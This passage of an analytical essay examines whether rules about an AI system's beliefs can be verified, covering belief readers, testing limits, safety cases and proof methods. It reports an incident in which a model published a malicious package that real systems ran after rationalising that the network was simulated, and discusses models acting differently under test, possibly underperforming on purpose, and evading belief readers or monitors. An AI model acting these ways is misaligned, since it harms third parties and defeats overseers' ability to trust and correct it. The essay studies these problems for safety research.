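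This is probably the best response to the objection, and it would make ontology mismatch much easier to manage. But a narrow rule covers only what the developers thought of. A dose that leaves the patient blind wouldn't break the rule about the heart. The developers could add eyes, kidneys and so on, but the original rule was attractive because it would also cover harms that nobody had listed. This is the same problem of validity as with the robot vacuum cleaner.

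One compromise is to have the system report simple facts and let people judge whether they amount to harm. The hospital's staff could ask what the dose will do to the patient's heart, sight and kidneys. They would still need to know which questions to ask. If they ask whether the dose will do anything else the patient would object to, the answer again depends on a broad concept.

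## Why checking the rule requires reading the beliefs

A narrow rule such as "never approve a dose you believe will stop the patient's heart" leaves less room for dispute than a rule about harm. But it still refers to a belief, so whoever checks it has to know what the hospital system believes. Under fairly weak assumptions, even a tool that proves the whole rule at once, without examining any particular belief, could be used to read beliefs.

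### The argument, premise by premise

Let B stand for the system's belief that an action is harmful, and b for the verdict of a belief reader.

1. The rule refers to B.
2. The architecture of a trained network doesn't show which part of its computation, if any, is B.
3. A verifier (the person or tool that tries to prove the rule) therefore has to work with a reader b.
4. Proving the rule for b proves it for B only if b matches B on every relevant input.
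5. Showing that b matches B is the problem of extracting the system's beliefs.

If all of this is right, nobody can verify the rule without solving the extraction problem, at least for beliefs about harm.

The argument doesn't apply to the rescue robot, because Dennis and colleagues could query the robot's stored facts directly, so b and B were the same. It doesn't apply to ordinary rules about neural networks either. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(*x*) ⇒ ψ(*N*(*x*)), meaning that whenever the input *x* meets one condition, the network's output *N*(*x*) meets another. "Never open the valve above 80 degrees" fits this form, and anyone can compute both sides, but a belief-based rule has an extra term that nobody knows how to compute.

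A verifier can sometimes check a rule about beliefs without a reader. For example, a network that refuses every request follows the rule "never take an action you believe to be harmful" whatever it believes. But a useful network acts on some inputs, and to prove that it doesn't believe those actions are harmful, the verifier needs a reader, which is any link between the network's computation and its beliefs.

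Suppose the hospital's reader detects the belief that a dose is too large but misses the belief that two drugs interact badly. A verifier proves that the system never approves a dose that the reader flags. Even if the proof is correct, the system could still approve a combination of drugs that it believes will kill the patient.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that a network will preserve caring behaviour if its decisions depend on the input only through a description of the roles involved. For this guarantee to apply to a language model, the model would first have to work out from raw text who needs help, who is affected and what an action would do. The paper leaves open whether large models form such a description internally.

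### One incident, two verdicts

In 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its models had attacked real computer systems while believing they were doing no harm, and it changed its mind within about two months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a piece of secret text. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In three incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems.

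In the most elaborate case, the Mythos 5 model found instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the network was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026.

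Anthropic relied mainly on this written reasoning in its July account. It attributed the attacks to a false belief that everything within reach was part of the exercise, and judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It also said that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, whatever it believed.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the strong claim about belief, because it had rested solely on what the models said they believed. By then, its researchers had several other kinds of evidence about Mythos 5:

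- They reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the copies read 79% of them as signs of a real system, compared with 1% in the model's own reasoning at the time.
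- They asked it follow-up questions. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.
- They examined its activations, which weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. This verdict is better supported than the one in July, but it doesn't settle what the model believed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural test in which an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it observed the statement to be false. Mythos 5 seems to pass this test for "this is a simulation", because it attacked freely and stopped once it had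 clear evidence to the contrary. By that test, it arguably kept the rule "never take an action you believe to be harmful". But it probably would have broken a rule that limited the risk of real harm to 1%, since it kept attacking in the reruns after acknowledging a higher risk than that.

The rule itself also has a flaw. If the model convinced itself that it was in a simulation, it could comply with the rule while its malware ran on other people's machines. Training that rewards finishing a task could encourage such convenient beliefs, and even a perfect belief reader would report them as sincere.

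Anthropic's researchers had the full transcripts, access to the activations and the ability to rerun the model as often as they liked. They also had only a handful of runs to examine. A proof that a system never acts while believing its action is harmful would have to cover every decision it could make.

### Turning a verifier into a belief reader

Conversely, if someone built a verifier that could correctly answer the question "Does this system ever act while believing the act is harmful?" for any network, an inspector could use it to find out what a network believes about a single case.

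Let *N* be a network and *x* an input, such as one patient's file with a request for a particular dose. We can build an altered system, *N*ₓ, that runs *N* exactly as before but overrides its decision. *N*ₓ approves the dose if the input is *x* and does nothing on any other input. The override only has to compare the input with a stored copy of *x*.

The inspector now gives *N*ₓ to the verifier. Since *N*ₓ acts only on *x*, it can break the rule only there. The verifier therefore answers yes exactly when the system believes the dose in *x* is harmful. The inspector can repeat this for any other patient, so the verifier works as a belief reader.

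With a rule that limits risk, the inspector can also find the probability that the system gives to harm. The verifier now has to say whether the system ever acts when it puts the risk at or above a chosen threshold. Each answer rules out half of the remaining range. Suppose the system puts the risk at 0.2, which the inspector doesn't know:

| Call | Threshold | Does the altered system break the limit? | Range left for the risk |
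|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | yes | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | yes | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2188 | no | 0.1875 to 0.2188 |
| 6 | 0.2031 | no | 0.1875 to 0.2031 |
| 7 | 0.1953 | yes | 0.1953 to 0.2031 |

After seven calls, the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008, so the inspector knows the probability to within 0.01. Three more calls would narrow the range to less than 0.001.

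The construction shows that verifying the rule is at least as hard as reading the belief it mentions. Nobody would read beliefs this way in practice, because each reading requires a complete verification, which would probably take a lot of work. With a verifier for harm, the inspector can read only beliefs about harm. If the verifier also accepted rules about other beliefs, such as "never act while believing that the diamond is gone", the inspector could read those beliefs in the same way.

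### What the construction assumes

The construction assumes that overriding the system's decision doesn't change its beliefs. This is plausible if a belief is an internal representation, because *N* still runs inside the altered system with the same weights and activations. A strict representationalist might object that the representation is no longer a belief because it no longer guides any action. The inspector could avoid this objection by wording the rule to cover the whole system's actions and the beliefs of the network inside it. Developers would probably want a verifier to handle such rules, since they often surround networks with filters that block or replace some outputs.

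A dispositionalist has a better objection, which is that the altered system has almost none of the pattern of behaviour that makes up a belief. It never warns anyone, never refuses a dose for a reason and never answers a question. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent's belief about a statement can't be identified from its behaviour if the agent would respond in the same way whether the statement was true or false. The altered system approves the dose in *x* whatever *N* has worked out about it. A verifier built on the dispositionalist account could correctly report that the altered system never breaks the rule, and the inspector would learn nothing about *N*.

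The inspector could reduce this problem by overriding only the signal that approves or refuses a dose, leaving the system's warnings and written answers alone. Many of the system's dispositions would survive, but a dispositionalist could still say that the belief had changed, so the construction is less convincing under dispositionalism. A dispositionalist still has to find out, however, how the original network would behave in a wide range of situations, including ones where it has a reason to hide its view.

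The verifier also has to accept altered networks. A developer might instead produce a *certificate*, a proof built along with one network that applies only to that network, so the inspector can't use an override. Still, the certificate alone reveals something about beliefs. If the developer has proved that the hospital system never approves a dose it believes is harmful, every approval shows that the system doesn't believe the dose is harmful. Refusals remain ambiguous, since the system might refuse a dose for some other reason.

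Another assumption is that the verifier always answers yes or no. Real verification tools can run out of time or return "unknown". If the verifier returns "unknown" for one altered system in ten, the inspector can still read the system's belief in the other nine cases. The construction doesn't rule out a tool that proves the rule for the original network by some shortcut and returns "unknown" for every altered version. Even then, the shortcut would have to show that the network doesn't believe any of its actions to be harmful.

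Finally, doing nothing mustn't count as an action. If a rule treats withholding a drug as a harmful act, the altered system could break the rule on thousands of inputs where it does nothing. The inspector would then need an option that the rule always permits, such as passing the case to a doctor.

### What a perfect test score can establish

Researchers could test a reader on many cases instead of proving that it matches the system's beliefs. Suppose they check 10,000 cases where they know what the system believes, and the reader is right every time. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The researchers could then say with 95% confidence that the reader is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time.

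This would be an excellent result for most purposes. But if the system goes on to make 100 million similar decisions, an error rate of 0.03% allows 30,000 mistaken readings. The limit falls only in proportion to the number of cases checked:

| Cases checked, all correct | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Errors allowed in 100 million similar decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
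| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Even the bottom row doesn't justify the word "never". The overall error rate can also be low while the reader misses many of the beliefs that matter. Suppose the system believes a dose is harmful in one decision out of 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain only about ten such cases. If the reader gets all ten right, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses at most 26% of such cases. They could collect more of them, but they would first need a way to recognise them.

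These figures apply only to decisions like the ones tested, and a system may be able to recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines tests by OpenAI and Apollo for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't share. A trained model rarely schemed under ordinary test conditions, but it did so substantially more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested. Neither condition matches real use, but the difference shows that awareness of a test can change its result.

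A system that recognises tests could also make tests of a belief reader unreliable. It might form different beliefs in real use, or represent them differently. In that case, 10,000 correct readings in tests wouldn't show how accurate the reader will be in real use, and neither would more tests of the same kind.

Negative results have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind argued that one of its models couldn't scheme, partly because it did badly on tests of *situational awareness*, its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that these tests can't distinguish a model that lacks this awareness from one that has it and chooses not to act on it. Only a model with some awareness of its situation would have a reason to do badly on purpose, so taking the low scores at face value already assumes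 much of what the argument is supposed to show.

### Checking each decision as it happens

An inspector doesn't have to prove the rule in advance. The hospital could run the reader on every decision and approve a dose only if the reader reports no belief that the dose is harmful. This solves part of the problem, because the combined system can't approve a dose that the reader flags, and guaranteeing this doesn't require a proof about how the network behaves on every possible input.

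However, the guarantee applies only to the reader's output. If the reader misses a harmful belief, the check does not block the dose. A run-time check therefore removes the need for a proof about every possible input, but it still requires extracting the belief. It needs a correct reading for one input at a time, which is what the override construction produces.

Run-time checking still has advantages. The reader has to work only on cases that actually occur, and the hospital can send doubtful ones to a doctor. The reader can also wait until the system has finished reasoning, which avoids reading a belief before the system has formed it. But before the system goes into use, nobody knows how often the reader will fail. Some decisions are also hard to interrupt safely. A hospital can usually delay a prescription for a few minutes, but a car can't wait that long to decide whether to brake.

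### Which problem comes back

Checking the rule brings back the problem of belief extraction, which Christiano and colleagues posed with the diamond in the vault. Belief extraction is only part of the problem of making AI systems safe. A perfect belief reader wouldn't make the hospital system care about patients, and it wouldn't correct the system's false beliefs or determine which rule its developers should write. Developers can also reduce many risks without reading beliefs, for example by limiting which drugs the system can order.

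Replacing a rule about the world with a rule about the system's beliefs can still be worthwhile, because reading its belief about one dose may be much easier than modelling human biology and everything that happens in the hospital. But if the system is a neural network, reading its beliefs is itself an unsolved problem.

### Readers that are only partly reliable

Someone could accept the argument and reply that safety doesn't require a proof. A reader that catches most harmful beliefs would prevent most of the harm a system does knowingly, and that could save many lives.

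This is a good reason to use imperfect readers. It is less clear how much they would add to other methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of direct comparisons as mixed. In some studies, probes matched or beat monitors that see only a model's text, for instance at catching models that answer unsafe requests with deliberate lies. But in another study, methods that use a model's internals did not measurably help an AI agent audit models for hidden problems. Even if imperfect readers help, they would support a different rule, such as "the system rarely acts while believing the act harmful".

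Another reply is that a reader doesn't have to match the system's beliefs exactly. The proof carries over as long as the reader never misses a case in which the system acts while believing the act harmful:

for every input *x* on which the system acts, if B(*x*) then b(*x*)

False alarms don't break this condition, so the premise that b must match B on every relevant input is stronger than necessary. Developers could instead aim for a reader whose only errors are false alarms.

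A cautious reader would raise many false alarms. Suppose again that the system believes a dose harmful in one decision out of 1,000, and that the reader catches every such case but also flags 2% of the others. Over 100 million decisions, it would raise 100,000 correct alarms and nearly two million false ones. Doctors might be able to check them all if each check took a few seconds, but people who see 20 false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully.

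Allowing one-sided errors makes the problem easier, but the harder part remains. A reader that flags every action never misses one the system believes is harmful, and it needs no information about the system's beliefs. But a useful reader has to pass many actions as safe. The developers then have to show that the system doesn't believe any of those actions is harmful, which they can't do without knowing what it believes about them.

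### Safety cases built on beliefs

Developers can also combine imperfect evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how an AI developer might write one and include an argument based on beliefs, which they credit to earlier work by Christiano. It has three steps:

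1. The developers can determine what the system believes.
2. The system believes that its actions won't lead to bad outcomes.
3. The system is informed and calibrated enough for people to rely on that belief.

The last step is there because a belief-based rule permits honest mistakes, whereas a safety case has to show that harm itself is unlikely.

Clymer and colleagues see this argument as most useful when people can't judge a system's work directly. Their example is an AI that produces 1,000 pages of dense technical research. A good record on short, easy tasks wouldn't show that those pages are safe to rely on. If developers could read the system's beliefs, they could check whether it believes its work is harmless.

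They rate each kind of argument on how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could give at best, and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. These are some of their ratings:

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system believes its actions are harmless | moderate | varies considerably | strong |
| Its internals show no suspicious reasoning | weak to moderate | moderate | moderate |
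| It can't reason dangerously without writing it down | strong | strong | weak to moderate |
| Formal proof of a safety property | weak | strong | strong |
| Developers can predict the behaviour of specially built test models | strong | moderate | strong |

No argument gets the top rating in all three columns. The belief argument does well on scalability because it could apply to a system of any ability, provided that people can keep the system under control while they investigate it. Its "moderate" rating for practicality looks generous, because Clymer and colleagues wrote that no experiment had definitively located a model's beliefs, or shown that language models represent beliefs at all except as a model of what internet users believe. Later research, such as the work on implanted facts, has weakened the second claim more than the first. The high rating for written reasoning has become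 harder to justify, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Affirmative safety*. They propose requiring developers to show regulators that certain risks are below fixed limits, using evidence about a system's behaviour, internals and training. They list belief extraction under formal arguments about internals, and write that there is no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. They consider research on formal statements about a model's beliefs promising but not ready for use. The two articles share two authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

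Wasil and colleagues also suggest a test close to what an inspector needs. Someone trains, say, 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, but an unknown number of them would disobey when nobody is watching. The developers have to identify those models from their internals alone. If a belief-reading method passed this test repeatedly, with different kinds of deception, that would be much better evidence that it works than accuracy on geography questions, though someone still has to build the deceptive models.

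### How much combining evidence helps

Combined evidence can be much stronger than any single piece. If a belief reader misses 5% of harmful actions and a separate monitor misses 10%, the two together miss only 0.5%, as long as their failures are independent. But when an argument needs several claims to be true at once, its uncertainties add up. Clymer and colleagues combine such claims with the rule

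P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

If developers are 90% confident in each of the three steps of the belief argument, given the steps before it, they can be only about 73% confident that all three hold. They would need other safeguards for the remaining 27%, since Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

The Mythos 5 incident shows why independence is hard to guarantee. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the attack. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed it, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the network as simulated too. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and cyberattack filters would have blocked the three main incidents. The hospital could similarly combine a belief reader with a fixed dose limit, which persuasive but mistaken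 reasoning couldn't change.

A reader can also lose its independence if developers use it during training, because a network rewarded for not setting off the reader may learn to evade it while keeping the same beliefs.

Recent safety cases combine evidence in this way, and belief readers play only a small part in them. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 combined exploratory studies of the model's internals with tests of its ability to hide its reasoning, exercises with model organisms, and an assessment of whether it recognised when it was being tested. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, disagreed mainly with the report's assessment of the model's alignment. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened that assessment.

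Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims, several with supporting claims. They include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. None of the eight is a claim that the models believe their actions are harmless. The report also acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

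This is a sensible way to argue while nobody can read beliefs reliably, but it falls far short of verification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's claims have a clear structure, but words like "somewhat unlikely" leave a lot to judgement. Outsiders may also have little evidence to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test a belief reader on the models.

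## Proving a property of a large network once it is defined

Suppose researchers find a correct belief reader and write it down as a formula. For each input *x* to the hospital system, *b*(*x*) is the probability that the system gives to the dose causing harm. The developers can now state a 1% limit on risk exactly:

for every input *x* on which the system approves the dose, *b*(*x*) < 0.01

If *b* is a calculation on the network's activations, the developers can attach it to the network as an extra output. The rule then concerns only the inputs and outputs of a slightly larger network, so it has the same form as "never open the valve above 80 degrees". But they still have to prove that the network follows the rule for every input. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test one by one.

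### Why the cases multiply

Many neural networks use *ReLU* neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For any input, each neuron is therefore either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to reason about. But a large network can have too many patterns to check one by one.

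Two neurons are enough to show this. Let *x* run from −1, for a dose far below the standard one, to 1, for a dose far above it. A tiny network computes a harm score:

score = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The developers want to prove that the score never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to bound each neuron separately. Neither neuron can output more than 1, so the score can't exceed 2, but that doesn't prove the rule. An exact method goes through the patterns one by one:

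| ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | Inputs with this pattern | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | *x* above 0 | 1 |
| off | on | *x* below 0 | 1 |
| off | off | *x* = 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – |

The score never exceeds 1, so the rule holds. The quick method couldn't prove it because it allowed for both neurons outputting 1 at once, which no input can cause.

Two neurons have four possible patterns, 20 have about a million, and 300 have about 10^90, which is more than the atoms in the observable universe. Many patterns never occur, and verification tools save time by ruling out whole groups of them at once. But Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, as Agarwal (2026) explains in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Anyone can confirm that a given input breaks the rule by running the network. However, unless P = NP, which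 few computer scientists expect, no method can quickly find such an input, or show that there isn't one, for every network.

This result is about the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to check. Agarwal considers exact tools practical for "moderate-sized components", such as embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers with a limited range of inputs. These components are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

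### What "No Certificate for Alignment" assumes

Agarwal goes further and argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned over an unlimited range of inputs. A verification procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a system that breaks the rule, *complete* if it certifies every system that follows the rule, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

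One of the two theorems behind this claim says that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from Katz and colleagues' result if P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide such questions in general, however long it runs. Agarwal accepts that this stronger version doesn't cover real language models, because they have limited memory and precision. Rice's theorem also applies only to properties that depend solely on a system's outputs. Two networks could give the same outputs and have different beliefs, so a belief-based rule doesn't qualify until someone attaches a reader as an extra output.

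The other theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, and its proof has a more serious limitation. Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a system that outputs 1 whenever *x* is greater than some number θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and if none of them falls in that range, it must give both systems the same verdict.

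The theorem assumes that the procedure has access only to the system's outputs. A verifier that can read the system's parameters could look up θ and compare it with 0.05. The theorem therefore limits what developers can learn from testing, but not what they can prove from a network's weights.

Agarwal tested a network with 32 hidden neurons against the rule that its output should be at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The test used *interval bound propagation*, which applies the quick method from the two-neuron example layer by layer. It certified up to 49% of the region, an area containing infinitely many inputs, without testing them individually. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this failure as the gap that the theorem predicts, but the method's loose bounds explain it at least as well. An exact tool could probably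 determine whether such a small network follows the rule.

There is still probably no fast procedure that gives the right verdict for every network. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about universal procedures. But the hospital's developers need a proof for only one network, and they can choose how to build and train it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) seems to take a balanced view. It accepts that such results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify, but concludes that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that works in open-ended use.

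### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to prove a property of it without checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to check them all for comparison.

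The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number in a list. A transformer's *attention* mechanism sets how much weight each item in the input gets. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number in the list usually dominates. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write proofs that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy:

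| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified lists | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof with simplified lists relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the list 12, 31, 50, 40, the simplified versions keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 40, and fill the other places with numbers from the list, as in 12, 12, 50, 40. No simplified list contains more than three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right about all the simplified versions, it is also right about the original list.

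The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. To stay valid, the guarantee must allow for the worst error these approximations could cause, so it drops to about 70%, although the networks' real accuracy is still 99.92%. The problem gets worse when several approximations feed into one another. Gross and colleagues separately approximated each matrix in a part of the network that multiplies several matrices together. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors didn't build up like this, but nobody had a short proof that they couldn't.

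These networks have a single layer, while large language models have dozens, so worst-case errors could grow at many more steps. The guarantees also cover only average accuracy, which is much weaker than a rule containing "never". A guarantee of 95.31% allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million lists. The method may be more useful for testing explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it this way, since a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter guarantee.

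### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this research, but concluded from it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental interactions that make no difference in practice. ARC instead proposes a *heuristic explanation*, in which researchers start by assuming that the parts are unrelated and revise their estimate whenever they find a relation between them.

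ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, and the goal is to explain why it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Someone who notices only that the last gate is an OR would expect TRUE 75% of the time, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE in three cases out of four. If they then notice that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, the estimate rises to 100%, because one half must always be true. The first estimate was reasonable given what the person had noticed, but it was wrong, which can happen when estimates don't require a proof.

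ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this approach to rare disasters. It assumes that developers have a *catastrophe detector*, a program *C* that reports whether an action would cause large-scale harm. If *M*(*x*) is the action that the AI system chooses for input *x*, they want to estimate

P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1)

for inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. They could run the system on many inputs and count the failures, but this doesn't work for very rare failures, since even a billion runs might not include one.

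Suppose the detector responds only when an action scores highly on 20 different features at once, and each feature is high for one input in 100. If the features are unrelated, the chance that all 20 are high is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Testing could not measure a probability that small. But if the features always occur together, the true probability is 1/100. The estimate is useful only if the search for relations between the features has been thorough.

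ARC accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, since computing them is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. It argues that developers need only enough accuracy to detect a system that would cause a catastrophe on purpose. Such a system might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested, but it would probably misjudge this occasionally. Its chance of causing a catastrophe would then be much higher than a harmless system's, even if both chances are too small to detect by testing.

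One simple method is to describe the typical activations at one layer, use that description to work out the next layer, and so on to the output. ARC gives an example where this fails. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but the description of the first layer doesn't include how its answer depended on the input, so the method treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. In ARC's experiments at the time, its methods hadn't beaten importance sampling, an existing technique that tests the relevant inputs more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for this.

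### ARC's plan in 2026

In a 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers gave a personal view of the current plan, which centres on the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that for any type of network and any desired precision, some *mechanistic* estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks of that type with random weights. The researcher acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour.

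An example from number theory shows the difference. Suppose every number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might instead start from the assumptions that the two scores are equally likely and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero, and the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The true average is also very close to zero. By the same logic, an AI system's good behavior in 1,000 tests would not count as evidence about the cases nobody tested.

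ARC's best result so far is for *multilayer perceptrons*, basic networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. ARC's algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs. It calculates statistics such as the mean and variance at each layer from those at the layer before, and needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. This is progress, but that accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. Training makes weights far from random, and any plan to cause harm would come from training. Estimating an average output is also easier than estimating the chance of a very rare output.

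The next step is therefore to find the structure that training adds and use it to correct the estimate. ARC faces an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. The overview describes this as a way to rewrite any program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights hid a dangerous behaviour this well, no practical examination of the finished network would find it.

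ARC plans to get around this by watching the training and recording new structure as it appears in the weights. Training uses a limited amount of computation, so ARC hopes that a process using a similar amount, running alongside it, can keep track of why the weights ended up as they did. This is a sensible response, since obfuscation hides how someone made a program, and an observer of the training would have seen that. The plan would be much harder to apply to a network that somebody else had already trained. It is also far from working. The overview says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

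### Doubts about the catastrophe detector

If the hospital's developers had a correct belief reader, they could define failure without a general catastrophe detector. They would count a failure whenever the system approved a dose and *b*(*x*) was at least 0.01, and then estimate how often this happens. ARC's plan defines failure as harm in the world, which removes the need for a reader but requires someone to build a program that recognises such harm.

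If the detector were fast and reliable, the hospital could run it on every decision and block the harmful ones, and would have little need for the estimate. ARC therefore assumes a detector that is too slow to run on every decision. Its default idea is to use a weaker AI system that developers trust as the detector, and give it extra time to examine each action, question the stronger system and run experiments. But extra time may not be enough for a weaker system to understand what a much stronger one is doing. And a system that people trust for short tasks may not stay trustworthy when many copies of it work on one problem for a very long time.

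ARC says it doesn't know how to build a suitable detector, but argues that even a poor one might be enough. If a thief in the vault example would be caught only once in a trillion attempts, a good enough estimator could still pick up that probability, and developers could train the system to reduce it. This fails if the detector has no chance of recognising some harmful action and the stronger system can predict that failure. ARC hopes to handle such cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag actions that look harmless for an unusual reason. It has given the detector less attention because it expects the estimates to be the harder part. That is a reasonable way to divide research, but developers couldn't use the method until both parts worked.

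It is also unclear which inputs the estimate should cover. A deceptive system could behave well until it sees something that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. The testers' input distribution would give that solution almost no chance of appearing, so the estimated risk would also be almost zero. ARC replies that the estimate should include whatever the system knows about the inputs it will meet. But the system's expectation that someone will solve the puzzle is a belief, and the estimate was supposed to avoid the problem of extracting beliefs. ARC acknowledges the close connection with eliciting latent knowledge.

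Developers might avoid this problem by learning about the world separately from the network. The 2026 overview argues that they can safely use samples to learn what people will ask an AI system, because nothing has shaped the world to fool them, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. The system also learned its expectations from data, so developers who modelled the same data in enough detail might arrive at the same expectations without reading them from the network. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan, and it is hard to see how developers would know that their model had captured everything the system learned.

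### Machine-checked proofs for ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Claude can also formalise advanced mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

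Claude proved a precisely defined property of the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a test program that calls a library at any of 239 specified points will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee covers inputs under 64 megabytes and assumes a particular mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

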